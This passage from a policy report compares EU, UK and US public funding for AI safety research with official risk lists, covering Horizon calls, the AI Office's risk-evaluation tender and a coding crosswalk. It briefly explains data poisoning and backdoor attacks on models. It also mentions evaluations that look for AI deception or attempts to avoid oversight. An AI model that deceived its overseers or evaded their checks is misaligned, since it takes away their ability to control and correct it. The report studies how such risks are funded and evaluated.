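The same call included the Horizon topic closest to the official risk lists, the European Commission's *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*. It had a budget of €7 million for two projects of €3 million to €4 million each. The table compares it with the call's six other topics, using shortened titles.

| Topic | Budget (€ million) | Share of call | Proposals | Funded |
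|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI across networks of computers | 30 | 22.7% | 73 | 4 |
| Enhanced learning for general-purpose AI | 30 | 22.7% | 22 | 2 |
| Advanced sensors | 25 | 18.9% | 88 | 4 |
| Soft robotics | 20 | 15.2% | 19 | 2 |
| Software engineering for AI | 15 | 11.4% | 56 | 3 |
| Assessing general-purpose AI | 7 | 5.3% | 28 | 2 |
| Generative AI for Africa | 5 | 3.8% | 214 | 3 |

The Commission set aside more than four times as much money for improving general-purpose models as for assessing them. Assessment may cost less because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the difference doesn't prove that officials considered it less important. Assessment is the only one of the seven topics whose title mentions risk.

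It had three expected outcomes, and projects had to contribute to some of them:

- new methods for evaluating what general-purpose models can do and what risks they pose
- use of the results by AI companies, policymakers and public institutions
- support for the AI Office when it evaluates models to enforce the AI Act, and for companies that check their own compliance

The last of these is unusual for a research grant because it names a regulator as a customer. The scope then set out three research areas. One was forecasting "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear as models grow without being specifically trained for. Another was assessing capabilities with "a significant economic impact or potential for misuse", with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and cybersecurity threats as examples. The third was interpretability, to find the mechanisms behind emergent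 capabilities.

Economic benefit and misuse thus share a research area. A team measuring how much a model speeds up bookkeeping could have applied under it, as could one measuring how much a model helps someone make a nerve agent. The scope does not name loss of control. The nearest phrase is in the introduction, where the Commission wants evaluations to cover models' "reliability, fairness, and alignment with human values". The entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, is titled *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* and has the same wording.

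Applicants could also choose "one or more" of the areas, so the two winners might not cover all three. Both could have worked on interpretability, for example, and neither on weapons. If each winner had picked one area at random, the chance that neither picked the misuse and economic impact area would have been (2/3)², or about 44 per cent. The real chance was probably lower, since a project worth more than €3 million can cover several areas.

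Other conditions affected who could apply. Projects had to start at technology readiness level 2, roughly an idea for an application, and reach level 5, a technology that has passed tests in realistic conditions. The scale runs from basic principles at 1 to a working system in normal use at 9. The Alignment Project had invited people to prove what a language model can hide, but a cryptographer would have struggled to fit such a theorem into this scale. The Commission also required experts from the social sciences and humanities, which brings in people who study how companies and the public will use an evaluation.

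Only organisations in the EU and eight other countries, including the UK, Canada and South Korea, could take part. This excluded American universities and companies, which have much of the expertise on the most advanced models.

The call closed on 2 October 2025. Reviewers placed 20 of the 28 proposals above the quality threshold, and these 20 requested a total of €75.2 million, nearly 11 times the budget. Other topics in the call had comparable ratios, about seven for enhanced learning and about 13 for software engineering. Seven proposals scored at least 14 out of 15, but the Commission funded only two and put one on a reserve list, with the cut-off at 14.5. The success rate of one in 14 was about the same as in the Alignment Project.

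The Commission's results don't name the two winning projects. Horizon's rules allow up to five months after the deadline to tell applicants the result and three more to sign the grants, so both projects should have received their money by June 2026. Until their descriptions can be matched to the three research areas, the €7 million is best treated as spending on evaluation, without a separate figure for misuse.

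### SecureAI: protecting AI from attackers

SecureAI, the topic with the larger safety budget, came from a different part of Horizon, the cybersecurity calls in Cluster 3, on civil security. The European Commission's *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems* offers €21.2 million for about five grants of €3 million to €4 million. Five grants at the maximum would use €20 million, so the budget could fund a sixth if some winners ask for less. The call includes two other topics, worth €20 million and €15 million.

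Successful proposals have to contribute to at least one of four outcomes:

- AI models and systems that resist different kinds of manipulation by an adversary
- defences against new families of attack
- methods for detecting and limiting attacks such as data poisoning, backdoors and forced misclassification
- AI that keeps data confidential and complies with regulation, so that governments and companies can run it in-house

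Data poisoning means corrupting the examples from which a model learns. Suppose a gang sends a bank thousands of small fraudulent payments that nobody reports. If the bank trains its fraud detector on those records, the detector learns to treat such payments as normal, and the gang can then send larger ones. The Commission wants projects to look for examples that don't resemble the rest, track where data came from, and validate the data automatically. For attacks on a finished model, it suggests adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the results.

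The part on privacy, "Private AI", covers where data and computation are allowed to go. In federated learning, ten hospitals can train a shared model without sharing their patients' records. Each hospital trains on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model. Homomorphic encryption goes further and lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. Both would be useful to a hospital that wants to keep its records from a foreign cloud company, whether or not it is concerned about AI safety.

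Apart from privacy, SecureAI covers the defence of AI systems against adversaries, which is almost exactly what the NSF's 2023 call excluded. The topic concerns only harm that people do to AI systems. It does not cover people who use a perfectly secure model to write malware, or models that pursue the wrong goal without outside interference. Backdoors are a partial exception because they also matter to alignment research, and the Alignment Project listed an open problem about them.

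The type of grant matters as well. The topic on assessing general-purpose AI was a "research and innovation action", which pays for new knowledge. SecureAI is an "innovation action", which pays for work closer to the market, such as prototypes and demonstrations. Reviewers of both types give marks out of five for excellence, impact and implementation, but in ranking innovation actions the Commission multiplies the mark for impact by 1.5:

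*Ranking score = excellence + 1.5 × impact + implementation*

A proposal with marks of 5 for excellence, 4 for impact and 5 for implementation would tie at 14 with one marked 4, 5 and 5 if both were research actions. Innovation actions multiply the impact mark by 1.5, so the first would get 16 and the second 16.5, and the proposal with better prospects of use would beat the one with better science. This weighting favours defences that a bank could install next year over fundamental work on why models are so easy to fool.

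Eligibility is also stricter. Organisations can take part only if they are based in an EU member state or a country associated with Horizon, and are not controlled by a company or government elsewhere. This excludes the European subsidiaries of American AI developers, even though their staff may know more about attacks on large models than anyone else in Europe. The Commission says the restriction protects the EU's strategic interests.

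Applications for SecureAI closed on 15 September 2026. Under the five-month rule, applicants may wait until mid-February 2027 for a result, so in early December 2026 SecureAI had a budget and a topic text but no announced projects.

### The January 2026 calls

The largest sums labelled "trustworthy AI" include the least identifiable safety research. In January 2026 the Commission opened two Cluster 4 calls worth €307.3 million (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 307m artificial intelligence and related technologies calls*, 2026). Of this, €221.8 million was for trustworthy AI services, innovative data services and the EU's strategic autonomy. A reader could easily mistake this for a large investment in safe AI.

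The phrase comes from the headings of the work programme. The version that the European Commission adopted on 11 December 2025 has one heading for "data-services and trustworthy artificial intelligence services" and another for strategic autonomy in digital technology, and the announcement combined the two. Three topics under the trustworthy AI heading have codes for the first of the 2026 digital calls. Two are about the "Open Internet Stack", a set of open software for the internet, and the third is about access to data. Judging by their titles, none is about AI safety.

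The other heading covers more AI, but the titles are about building and using the technology. In the parts of the programme on materials, data services and emerging technologies, 16 topics have codes for the two 2026 calls that appear to match the announcement. They include AI for science, AI agents for real-world applications, robots for manufacturing, quantum sensors, photonics and semiconductors. None of the 16 titles mentions safety, robustness, misuse or alignment.

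Titles are an imperfect guide to what a topic covers. A topic on AI agents may well contain a paragraph on reliability, just as the 2025 topic on enhanced learning had a research area for trustworthy decisions. But the Commission does not divide a topic's budget by paragraph, so even the full text would not show how much money goes to such work. The defensible figure for money set aside specifically for safety under these 16 titles is zero. Counting the whole €221.8 million as safety funding would be a much worse error than leaving out an occasional paragraph on safety.

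The Commission uses the word "frontier" in the title of one later topic, the "EU Frontier AI Initiative", planned for 2027. The initiative is meant to develop frontier AI solutions "that are safe and computationally efficient". Safety is again a quality of the technology Europe plans to build, listed alongside efficiency.

### The AI Office's contract

The AI Office's 2025 tender, *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, opened on 2 May, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Bids were due by 25 August, according to Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). Werner adds that the money came from the Digital Europe Programme, a separate EU fund for deploying digital technology, so it does not count towards Horizon's research spending.

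The total was €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The summary in the official notice lists the six lots but not their individual budgets. Arustamian, who worked for a firm that helps companies bid for EU contracts, gives those amounts in a forum post, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025). They add up exactly to the official total, which makes them more credible but doesn't confirm each one. The shares in the table are calculated from these amounts.

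| Lot | Subject | Budget (€ million) | Share of contract | Share of the five risk lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | 1.80 | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| 2 | Cyber offence | 2.00 | 22.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | Loss of control | 1.80 | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | 1.20 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | 1.20 | 13.2% | 15.0% |
| 6 | Interface for agentic evaluations | 1.08 | 11.9% | Not applicable |

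The first four subjects are the ones the Code of Practice later named. The fifth, "sociotechnical risks", is the vaguest. Arustamian describes it as bias, discrimination, and threats to free speech or health that emerge at scale, while Werner mentions disruption of society and the erosion of democratic processes. Under either description, the EU was buying work on subjects that the UK's institute had moved away from a few months earlier, when it said it would not focus on bias.

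These sums are small compared with Horizon grants. One such grant, for assessing general-purpose AI, is about €3.5 million, nearly twice the value of the contract lot on biological and similar weapons.

### What the contractors do

The European Commission gave the five risk lots the same basic tasks, though their extent varies. The contractor and the AI Office first hold workshops to build a risk model, which describes how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. They then use it to derive scenarios, and thresholds for when a result is serious enough to matter.

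A simple example shows why the risk model has to come before the tests. Suppose an attack needs four steps, and that an attacker without AI would succeed at them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is the product:

*P = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.02*

An AI model that raises the first probability from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the overall chance, from 0.02 to 0.06. A model that raises the last probability from 0.8 to 1.0 also adds 20 percentage points to one step, but it raises the overall chance only to 0.025. Evaluators who tested only the last step would see an impressive result and miss how little it changes the overall chance.

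Once the scenarios exist, the contractor fits existing public tests into the framework and develops new ones to fill the gaps. The new tools stay private to the Commission. A company that knows the questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then reflects memorization. Horizon's rules are nearly the opposite. Benchmarks from the assessment topic must be available to AI companies, policymakers and others, and open access is the norm unless there is a legitimate reason against it. Researchers need public benchmarks to check each other's work, but a regulator also needs tests that companies haven't seen.

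The contractor also writes a reference procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments. Without them, two evaluators could test the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions, and the company would have grounds to object to either evaluator's findings.

For complex questions, the AI Office can order extra studies, such as red-teaming and uplift studies. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous, usually by testing them on a harmless substitute task. If 30 of 100 volunteers complete the task with the model and 10 of 100 complete it without, the uplift is 20 percentage points, and the risk model is then used to judge how much that matters. Uplift studies work well for weapons and cyberattacks but poorly for loss of control, where there is no attacker to help. Contractors on the loss-of-control lot would have to look for signs such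 as deception or attempts to avoid oversight.

Contractors regularly brief the AI Office on new models, incidents, sources of risk, ways to draw out hidden abilities, and safeguards. These briefings are especially important in a three-year contract because any model they test in the first year will probably be obsolete by the third.

Lot 6 covers a technical capability that applies to several risks, so the contract is not divided purely by risk. The winner supplies software, cloud support and a method for running many kinds of benchmark, with an emphasis on AI agents. To test whether an agent can break into a network, for example, evaluators have to give it a simulated network, let it act for hours and record everything it does. The European Commission has cited this lot as an example of how it might deal with the risks of agents, while calling its regulatory thinking about agents preliminary.

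### Who won

The winners of two lots have announced their selection. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, leads Lot 1. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, provide threat modelling, weapons expertise and evaluation engineering. If the contract is worth the full €1.8 million, the six organisations share about €600,000 a year for three years.

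SecureBio (2026) describes the job as its second major government contract for such evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The same specialists are therefore helping two governments decide how to test for biological risk, which saves effort but means a mistake in their methods could affect both.

A consortium led by the consultancy Technopolis Group won Lot 5. Technopolis's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark among the partners, with academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. Its description of the tasks follows the tender closely but adds a "technical compliance toolkit".

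Before the deadline, Arustamian complained that EU tenders on AI usually go to the same consultants, who know the paperwork but not the subject, and urged AI safety organisations to bid. The two known results partly support that complaint. Specialists won the lot on weapons, while an experienced consultancy won the sociotechnical lot, though with support from research organisations.

The winners of the lots on cyber offence, loss of control and the agentic interface do not seem to have announced their awards, and neither does the leader of Lot 4, on which FAR.AI will do red-teaming on harmful manipulation as a subcontractor. The lots without a known leader account for about €6.1 million, or two-thirds of the contract. Their purpose is still clear from the tender, because the buyer sets the categories in a procurement contract before anyone bids.

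### Why enforcement leads to named risks

Most of the difference comes from the tender's legal basis, for which the European Commission cites three articles of the AI Act. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor whether companies comply. Article 92 lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks at EU level. Article 93 lets the Commission request safeguards or restrict a model's availability.

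Restricting a model could cost a company billions, so the Commission would have to identify the danger and show evidence for it. If it suspected that a new model makes cyberattacks much easier, it would need a scenario in which the model contributes to an attack, a threshold that it set beforehand, and a test result above that threshold. A trustworthiness score of 62 out of 100 would be of little use, because the company could reply that a low mark for explainability isn't evidence of a hacking risk. Each risk also needs its own experts, since a virologist can't judge whether a chatbot manipulates voters. Separate lots let the Commission hire somebody suitable for each risk.

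The AI Office could hardly do all this alone. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, who mostly have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That background may help with cyber offence but is less useful for nuclear materials or psychological manipulation.

The Commission has no such duty when it funds research, so if no Horizon project studies loss of control, it has missed some research but has not failed to enforce a law. Applicants have their own ideas, and the Commission wants results that European companies will use. A company can sell a secure model, or one that explains its decisions, more easily than a threshold for biological risk. Properties are also more flexible categories than risks, since better robustness could help a car, a hospital and a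 power station, and officials don't have to predict which will need it most.

Horizon's drafters were probably thinking about the named risks, since the 2025 assessment topic mentions weapons and cybersecurity threats and lists support for the AI Office among its outcomes. Its wording is also closer to the tender's than that of any other Horizon topic, as we would expect if enforcement leads drafters to name risks. But a funder can base a category on risk without enforcement powers. The UK's institute built the Alignment Project around misalignment, although it had no power to restrict a model.

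The two approaches may be moving closer together. In July 2026 the European Commission published a plan for AI and cybersecurity that includes understanding advanced AI and its risks "before market release". The Commission intends to launch a call to establish an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, with the stated aim of nurturing "homegrown expertise". The plan's summary does not include a budget or the type of funding (grants or contracts).

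## Whether the funded categories matched the official risk lists

Only the AI Office's contract comes close to reproducing an official risk list. The grant programmes overlap with the lists to varying degrees, and how much depends on what counts as a match, since a call can cover the same harms in different words or use the same words for something else. Four tests help to separate these cases:

- Names: the call uses the list's class names.
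- Order: the list, or a public draft of it, came out before the call.
- Citation: the call cites the list.
- Coverage: the call covers the list's classes without large gaps or additions.

The tests differ in strength. Passing the order test shows only that officials could have used the list, which is true of almost any call after 2023. A citation is much better evidence, although officials can use a list without citing it. Shared names fall in between. "Cyber offence" is unusual enough to suggest a common source, whereas anyone might write "reliability".

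### A crosswalk of eight programmes

The mapping below is unofficial, because no funder has matched its categories to the four classes of harm. "Named" means a call's topics or expected outcomes name the class or a harm that belongs only to it. "Implied" means the class appears only in the call's introduction or is covered by a broader topic. As in the count of British systemic projects, misuse includes attacks on AI systems.

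| Programme | Misalignment | Misuse | Malfunction | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Implied | Excluded (attacks on AI), otherwise absent | Named | Absent |
| DARPA and NSF, AI Forge | Named | Named (attacks on AI only) | Implied | Absent |
| UK, Systemic AI Safety Grants | Implied, but work on models excluded | Named | Named | Named |
| UK, Challenge Fund | Named | Named | Implied | Implied |
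| UK, Alignment Project | Named | Absent | Implied | Absent |
| EU, assessing general-purpose AI | Implied | Named | Implied | Implied |
| EU, SecureAI | Absent | Named (attacks on AI only) | Absent | Absent |
| EU, AI Office contract | Implied | Named | Implied | Implied |

Six of the eight programmes name misuse, though two of those six cover only attacks on AI systems. Only the Systemic AI Safety Grants name structural risk. Most programmes imply malfunction without naming it, perhaps because funders think asking for "reliable" systems already covers it.

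The contract's lot on loss of control was the hardest to classify. The international report classes loss of control as a malfunction, but it usually results from misalignment, so the lot counts as "implied" in both columns. The NSF's phrase "competently achieving unintended objectives" appears in the call's introduction, so it counts as only implied misalignment.

### The American and British calls

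The NSF's call shares some vocabulary with NIST's framework, published a month earlier, but uses it differently. NIST pairs "resilient" with "secure", while the NSF wanted resilience to rare events and excluded security research. Of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, "valid and reliable" and "safe" have clear counterparts in the call. Security and resilience, interpretability, and accountability have partial ones, and privacy and fairness have none. The nearest thing to accountability is the NSF's measure of success, which was whether developers could explain informally why a system was safe and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. The programme description cites no risk list.

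AI Forge copied an official document much more closely, but the document was the White House's AI Action Plan rather than a risk list. AI Forge's original three headings (interpretability, control and adversarial robustness) are the three subjects that the plan had named a year earlier. None of NIST's twelve risk classes for generative AI, available since 2024, became a heading.

The UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants are best compared with the risk list in the interim international report of May 2024. The AI Security Institute hosts that report's secretariat, according to *International Resource* (2025), a procurement notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff almost certainly knew the list. Seven of the report's 13 subclasses have a clear counterpart in the grant guidance: manipulation of public opinion, cyber offence, dual-use science, unreliable products,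 bias, labour markets and market concentration. For example, the Institute asked what market structure implies for systemic risks and how to prepare for AI systems that "suddenly become unavailable". Fake content that harms individuals, loss of control, and privacy have partial counterparts. The global AI divide, the environment and copyright have none.

This is fairly broad coverage for a call that hardly uses the report's class names. Most of the guidance's headings are sectors, such as transport and education, and the research it cites is academic. Someone who compared only the headings would conclude that the two documents had little in common.

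The Challenge Fund's priorities are closer to the two classes of risk in the Bletchley Declaration. Safeguards correspond to "intentional misuse", and control and alignment correspond to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The fund's priority on societal resilience fits neither class. The Alignment Project covers only the second class. The UK AI Security Institute referred applicants who wanted more ideas to overviews by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, not to an official list.

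### The EU contract and the drafts of the Code

The AI Office cannot have copied the final Code of Practice into its contract, because the tender came first. The tender opened on 2 May 2025, according to MLex, and the final Code arrived ten weeks later. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the same day as the AI Act's deadline for the Code, which the drafters missed. The AI Office seems to have settled the division into six lots even earlier, because the Future of Life Institute described them before the search for contractors began. The sequence is easy to get wrong because Werner reported the tender on 17 July, a week after the Code was finished.

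Three public drafts had appeared by then. The first, dated 14 November 2024 in MLex's *Draft of EU General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice published by Commission* (2024), had six types of systemic risk, which DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* lists. The second draft used the name "loss of human oversight". The third, published on 11 March 2025, went back to "loss of control" because stakeholders found it clearer. It also cut the number of risks that companies must always assess to four and moved others to an optional list.

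| Lot in the tender | First draft, November 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN risks | A type of its own | Must assess |
| Cyber offence | A type of its own | Must assess |
| Loss of control | A type of its own, with automated AI research as another type | Must assess; includes automated AI research |
| Harmful manipulation | "Persuasion and manipulation" | Must assess |
| Sociotechnical risks | Large-scale discrimination only | Optional: fundamental rights, society as a whole |

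The contract's lot names match the third draft best. For example, "harmful manipulation" is the exact term in the third draft, but not in the earlier summary. In breadth, however, the contract is closer to the first draft. The first draft's six risk types all fit within the five risk lots if automated AI research is counted under loss of control and discrimination under sociotechnical risks.

The contract passes the names test for four of its five risk lots. It also passes the order test, because the list came out about seven weeks before the tender. Seven weeks is a short time to prepare a €9 million tender, so officials may have written the lots before the drafters finished the list. The contract fails the citation test because the European Commission's notice cites three articles of the AI Act but not the Code or any draft of it.

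### What the sociotechnical lot changes

Apart from its lot on sociotechnical risks, the contract exactly matches the four mandatory risks in the European Commission's third draft. The draft's list of risks has no category by that name, so the lot makes the match worse on a strict reading. On a looser reading it improves the match, because it covers much of what the draft had made optional. Outside descriptions of the lot mention discrimination, free speech and democratic processes, all of which the draft gives as examples of optional risks.

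The digital rights group CDT criticized the optional list in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that the drafters read the AI Act too narrowly. The drafters excluded harms that less advanced models also cause, because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. CDT argues that the Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions fundamental rights, and that greater capability can make discrimination worse. It cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

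The drafters called the excluded risks serious but said that other laws, including the EU's Digital Services Act, dealt with them better. CDT points out that the act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, so it would not require them from an AI developer without such a service. Outside assessors might not examine the excluded risks either, because the draft required them to check only the risks that a company had identified. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), similarly complained that fundamental rights were "only included on an informational basis" in the Code.

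Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, warns in *EU AI Act* that the list of four mandatory risks could shut smaller developers out. It calls cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four.

The sociotechnical lot would give the AI Office its own tests for discrimination even if a company chose not to test a new model for it. This partly addresses the criticism, but there is no evidence that the criticism led to the lot. The letter and the tender were only weeks apart, and the first draft had already included discrimination.

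### The Horizon grants and the overall result

Horizon's topic on assessing general-purpose AI names two of the Code's four risks, weapons and cybersecurity threats, but not loss of control or manipulation. SecureAI names none of the four. Its subject does match some of the possible sources of systemic risk listed in the European Commission's third draft of the Code, which include "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" and the theft of models.

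| Programme | Official list | Names | Order | Citation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NIST framework | A few words | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| AI Forge | NIST's generative AI risks | Fail | Pass | None known | Fail |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Interim international report | Mostly fail | Pass | Fail | Partial |
| Challenge Fund | Bletchley Declaration | Partial | Pass | None known | Pass, with one addition |
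| Alignment Project | Bletchley Declaration | Partial | Pass | Fail | One class of two |
| Assessing general-purpose AI | Drafts of the Code | Two of four | Probably pass | AI Act only | Partial |
| SecureAI | Final Code | Fail | Pass | None known | Fail |
| AI Office contract | Third draft of the Code | Four of five | Pass | AI Act only | Pass, with one addition |

No programme is known to have cited an official risk list, and how well the funded categories match depends on which list is used. The Alignment Project covers half of the risk classes in the Bletchley Declaration but would cover only a small share of those in the international report.

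### Where the categories came from

If officials copied a risk list, their categories should have the same names and the same omissions. For comparison, the "four primary risk categories" in an AI developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), dated a month after the final Code, are the Code's four, under the same names. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025), a study of how American federal agencies govern AI through grants, describes a similar case. A January 2025 grant notice from the National Institute of Justice used language that drew on a White House memo to require applicants to identify risks to safety and rights. The AI Office's contract has the Code's names but not its omissions, so officials probably used the draft without treating it as binding. The NSF's call has no similar signs of copying.

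Experts who worked on both a list and a call could have produced the same categories without copying. The lists did share some people and text. The Code's third draft, published by the European Commission, takes its definition of a fully open model from the 2025 international report. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that report as what the UK government calls "a direct Ministerial Appointment", also helped lead the drafting of the Code and advises the Alignment Project. But his working group on the Code dealt with technical safeguards. The list of risks would more naturally have fallen to a different group, chaired by Matthias Samwald, which dealt with risk assessment.

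The AI Office links the Code and the tender more directly, because it selected the people who led the Code's drafting and then wrote the tender. The later movement of experts is weaker evidence, because Technopolis Group, which helped prepare the Code, won the sociotechnical lot only after the AI Office had defined it. In Britain, the Institute hosted the secretariat of the international report but organised its systemic grants quite differently from the report, so working in the same organisation doesn't guarantee shared categories.

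The categories in the British grants most likely came from researchers. The systemic guidance's first question, on which parts of society AI will affect, cites a 2018 paper by Shahar Avin, one of the programme's two leaders, and colleagues. The Alignment Project's list of research areas mostly follows academic fields and the Institute's own work. The overviews the project suggests to applicants include one by Anthropic, which also backed the fund. This is the clearest case of a funder directing applicants to a private backer's ideas, although the Institute did not adopt those ideas as headings.

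There is less evidence about private influence on the NSF. The agency says only that its programme "builds on the joint goals" of the NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The four officials listed as contacts came from three of the NSF's computing divisions, including computer and network systems. This fits the other signs that existing research fields supplied most of the categories. In the European Commission's database, the title of the EU topic on assessing general-purpose AI names the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership in brackets. Industry may therefore have had some influence, but the entry doesn't show which categories, if any, it supplied.

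The Commission's legal duty to enforce the AI Act explains part of the EU contract, including why it names risks. The European Commission says in its notice that it needs the contractors "to carry out these enforcement tasks". *Looking ahead* (2025), an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study of how the AI Office and the British institute might cooperate, also distinguishes the AI Office from the institute as a regulator. But the AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to five broad areas, from public health to society as a whole, and using those areas as lots would have produced five different lots. The definition's reference to fundamental rights may explain the sociotechnical lot, but the other four names more likely came from the drafts of the Code.

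The United States had no comparable duty. Bateyko and Levy report that the White House's 2024 rules on managing AI risks exempted grants, although advocacy groups had asked for them to be included, and that the 2025 replacement does not cover grants either. Even if they had covered grants, the rules would have governed how grant-holders use AI, not what they study, and the NSF's call came before both. The NSF's review system required a safety guarantee from every applicant, which favoured some kinds of research, but it did not prescribe a list of risks.

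### Studies that map funding or policy onto risks

No published study seems to have sorted government grants for AI safety research by an official risk list. In the closest work on funding, Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 grant notices that federal agencies outside defence and intelligence had posted between 2009 and 2024. A keyword search found 633 that mentioned AI, and they kept 407 after reading them. Only nine grant programmes had review criteria or conditions specific to AI. Bateyko and Levy were studying how agencies regulate AI through grants, so they did not sort the notices by type of harm. Anyone who does so could miss relevant material by relying on the notices' summaries or the related spending records, because many notices discussed AI in ways that neither captured.

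*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that compares countries, includes both funding and risk lists as consecutive criteria. The first is whether a government has dedicated funding for AI safety research, and the second is whether a government or national institution has published a method, taxonomy or tiered framework for assessing AI risks. A government can meet both even if its funders have never looked at its risk list.

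Studies of policy documents are more common, and many use the MIT AI Risk Repository, which *The AI risk repository* (2024) introduced. The repository sorts risks from published frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Its "malicious actors" domain is close to misuse, and its socioeconomic and environmental domain is close to structural risk. Misalignment and malfunction are harder to separate because both fall under the domain for system failures and limitations.

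*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses the repository to examine more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents. It scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 subdomains, and "good coverage" requires several sentences of clear, specific description. The NSF's four words on unintended objectives would not meet that standard. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) applies the same subdomains to a single document, matching them to the risks that OpenAI chose to evaluate.

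Other studies use different schemes. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares government policies in the EU, the United States and China with the policies of 16 companies. It has 314 categories, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) sorts remedies instead of harms, using 13 documents from governments, standards bodies and research organisations. This might suit the Challenge Fund better, because the fund's priorities are also remedies.

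*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of companies, covers 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest companies and records which of the repository's 24 risks they acknowledge. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination and 15 per cent misalignment. The public funders had nearly the opposite emphasis. Seven of the eight programmes in the crosswalk name or imply misalignment, and the British institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025.

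### How far coders agree

Such comparisons are only as good as the coding behind them. Researchers often measure agreement between two coders with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)*

Here *pₒ* is the share of items on which the coders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two coders decide whether grants concern misuse, and they agree on 80 per cent of them. If each coder says yes to half the grants, chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is 0.6. If each coder says yes to only a tenth, chance agreement is 82 per cent and kappa is slightly below zero. For a rare category, high raw agreement can therefore be no better than chance.

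In the study of companies, Saeri and colleagues measured agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk. They report kappas of 0.43 to 0.72 between human coders, and 0.64 to 0.88 between a language model and human coders. Choosing one of 24 risks is probably harder.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) tested a language model on sorting risks into the repository's seven domains. The model's classifications matched the repository's 83 per cent of the time, and the researchers concluded that some of the disagreements were not errors. In one disagreement, the model classified the risk from an ideal system "used for a purpose unintended by its creators" as misuse, while the repository classified it as system failure. The same boundary is hard to draw in the crosswalk, because an agent that causes harm might have a fault, a wrong goal or a malicious user.

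Human coding is also an imperfect standard. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) tested a language model against 300 harms from news stories that researchers had sorted by hand, a test that is only valid if the hand-sorting is sound. *The AI risk repository* acknowledges that having two people extract and code every risk would have reduced bias and error. Labels outside research can be even looser. *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems (SecureAI)*, a page on the grant-search website Granted AI, presents the EU topic as relevant to "youth AI safety" but says it is "not exclusively focused on youth".

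A second reader who agreed with 83 per cent of the crosswalk's 32 cells would change five or six of them. Most of the changes would probably be among the 12 cells marked "implied", which can each depend on a single phrase in a call's introduction.

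## How the money divided among the categories

The crosswalk shows which risks the funders invited work on, but not how much they spent on each. No funder has published its spending by class of risk, so outsiders have to estimate it. The simplest method puts misalignment at about 69 per cent of the grant money, malfunction at 21 per cent and structural risk at 10 per cent. Misalignment remains the largest category under most changes to the method, but it falls to second if even a tenth of Horizon Europe's "trustworthy AI" money counts as safety research.

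### Announced, awarded and paid

Announced money is what a government says it will spend, awarded money is what it has committed to particular projects, and paid money is what researchers have received. These amounts can differ widely. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, checked the federal database USAspending for an NSF grant for misinformation research that the agency terminated in April 2025, ten weeks before its end date. The database showed $881,188 committed and $513,101 paid. The grant wasn't part of an AI safety programme, but the same thing could happen to one that was.

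There seems to be no published total of payments for any of the AI safety programmes. The NSF has announced $20 million and reported awards of $10.9 million, all from the first round. For the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the government announced £8.5 million and the Institute awarded less than half of that. Bengio and colleagues put those awards at "up to £4 million", which is a maximum, not the sum of the actual grants.

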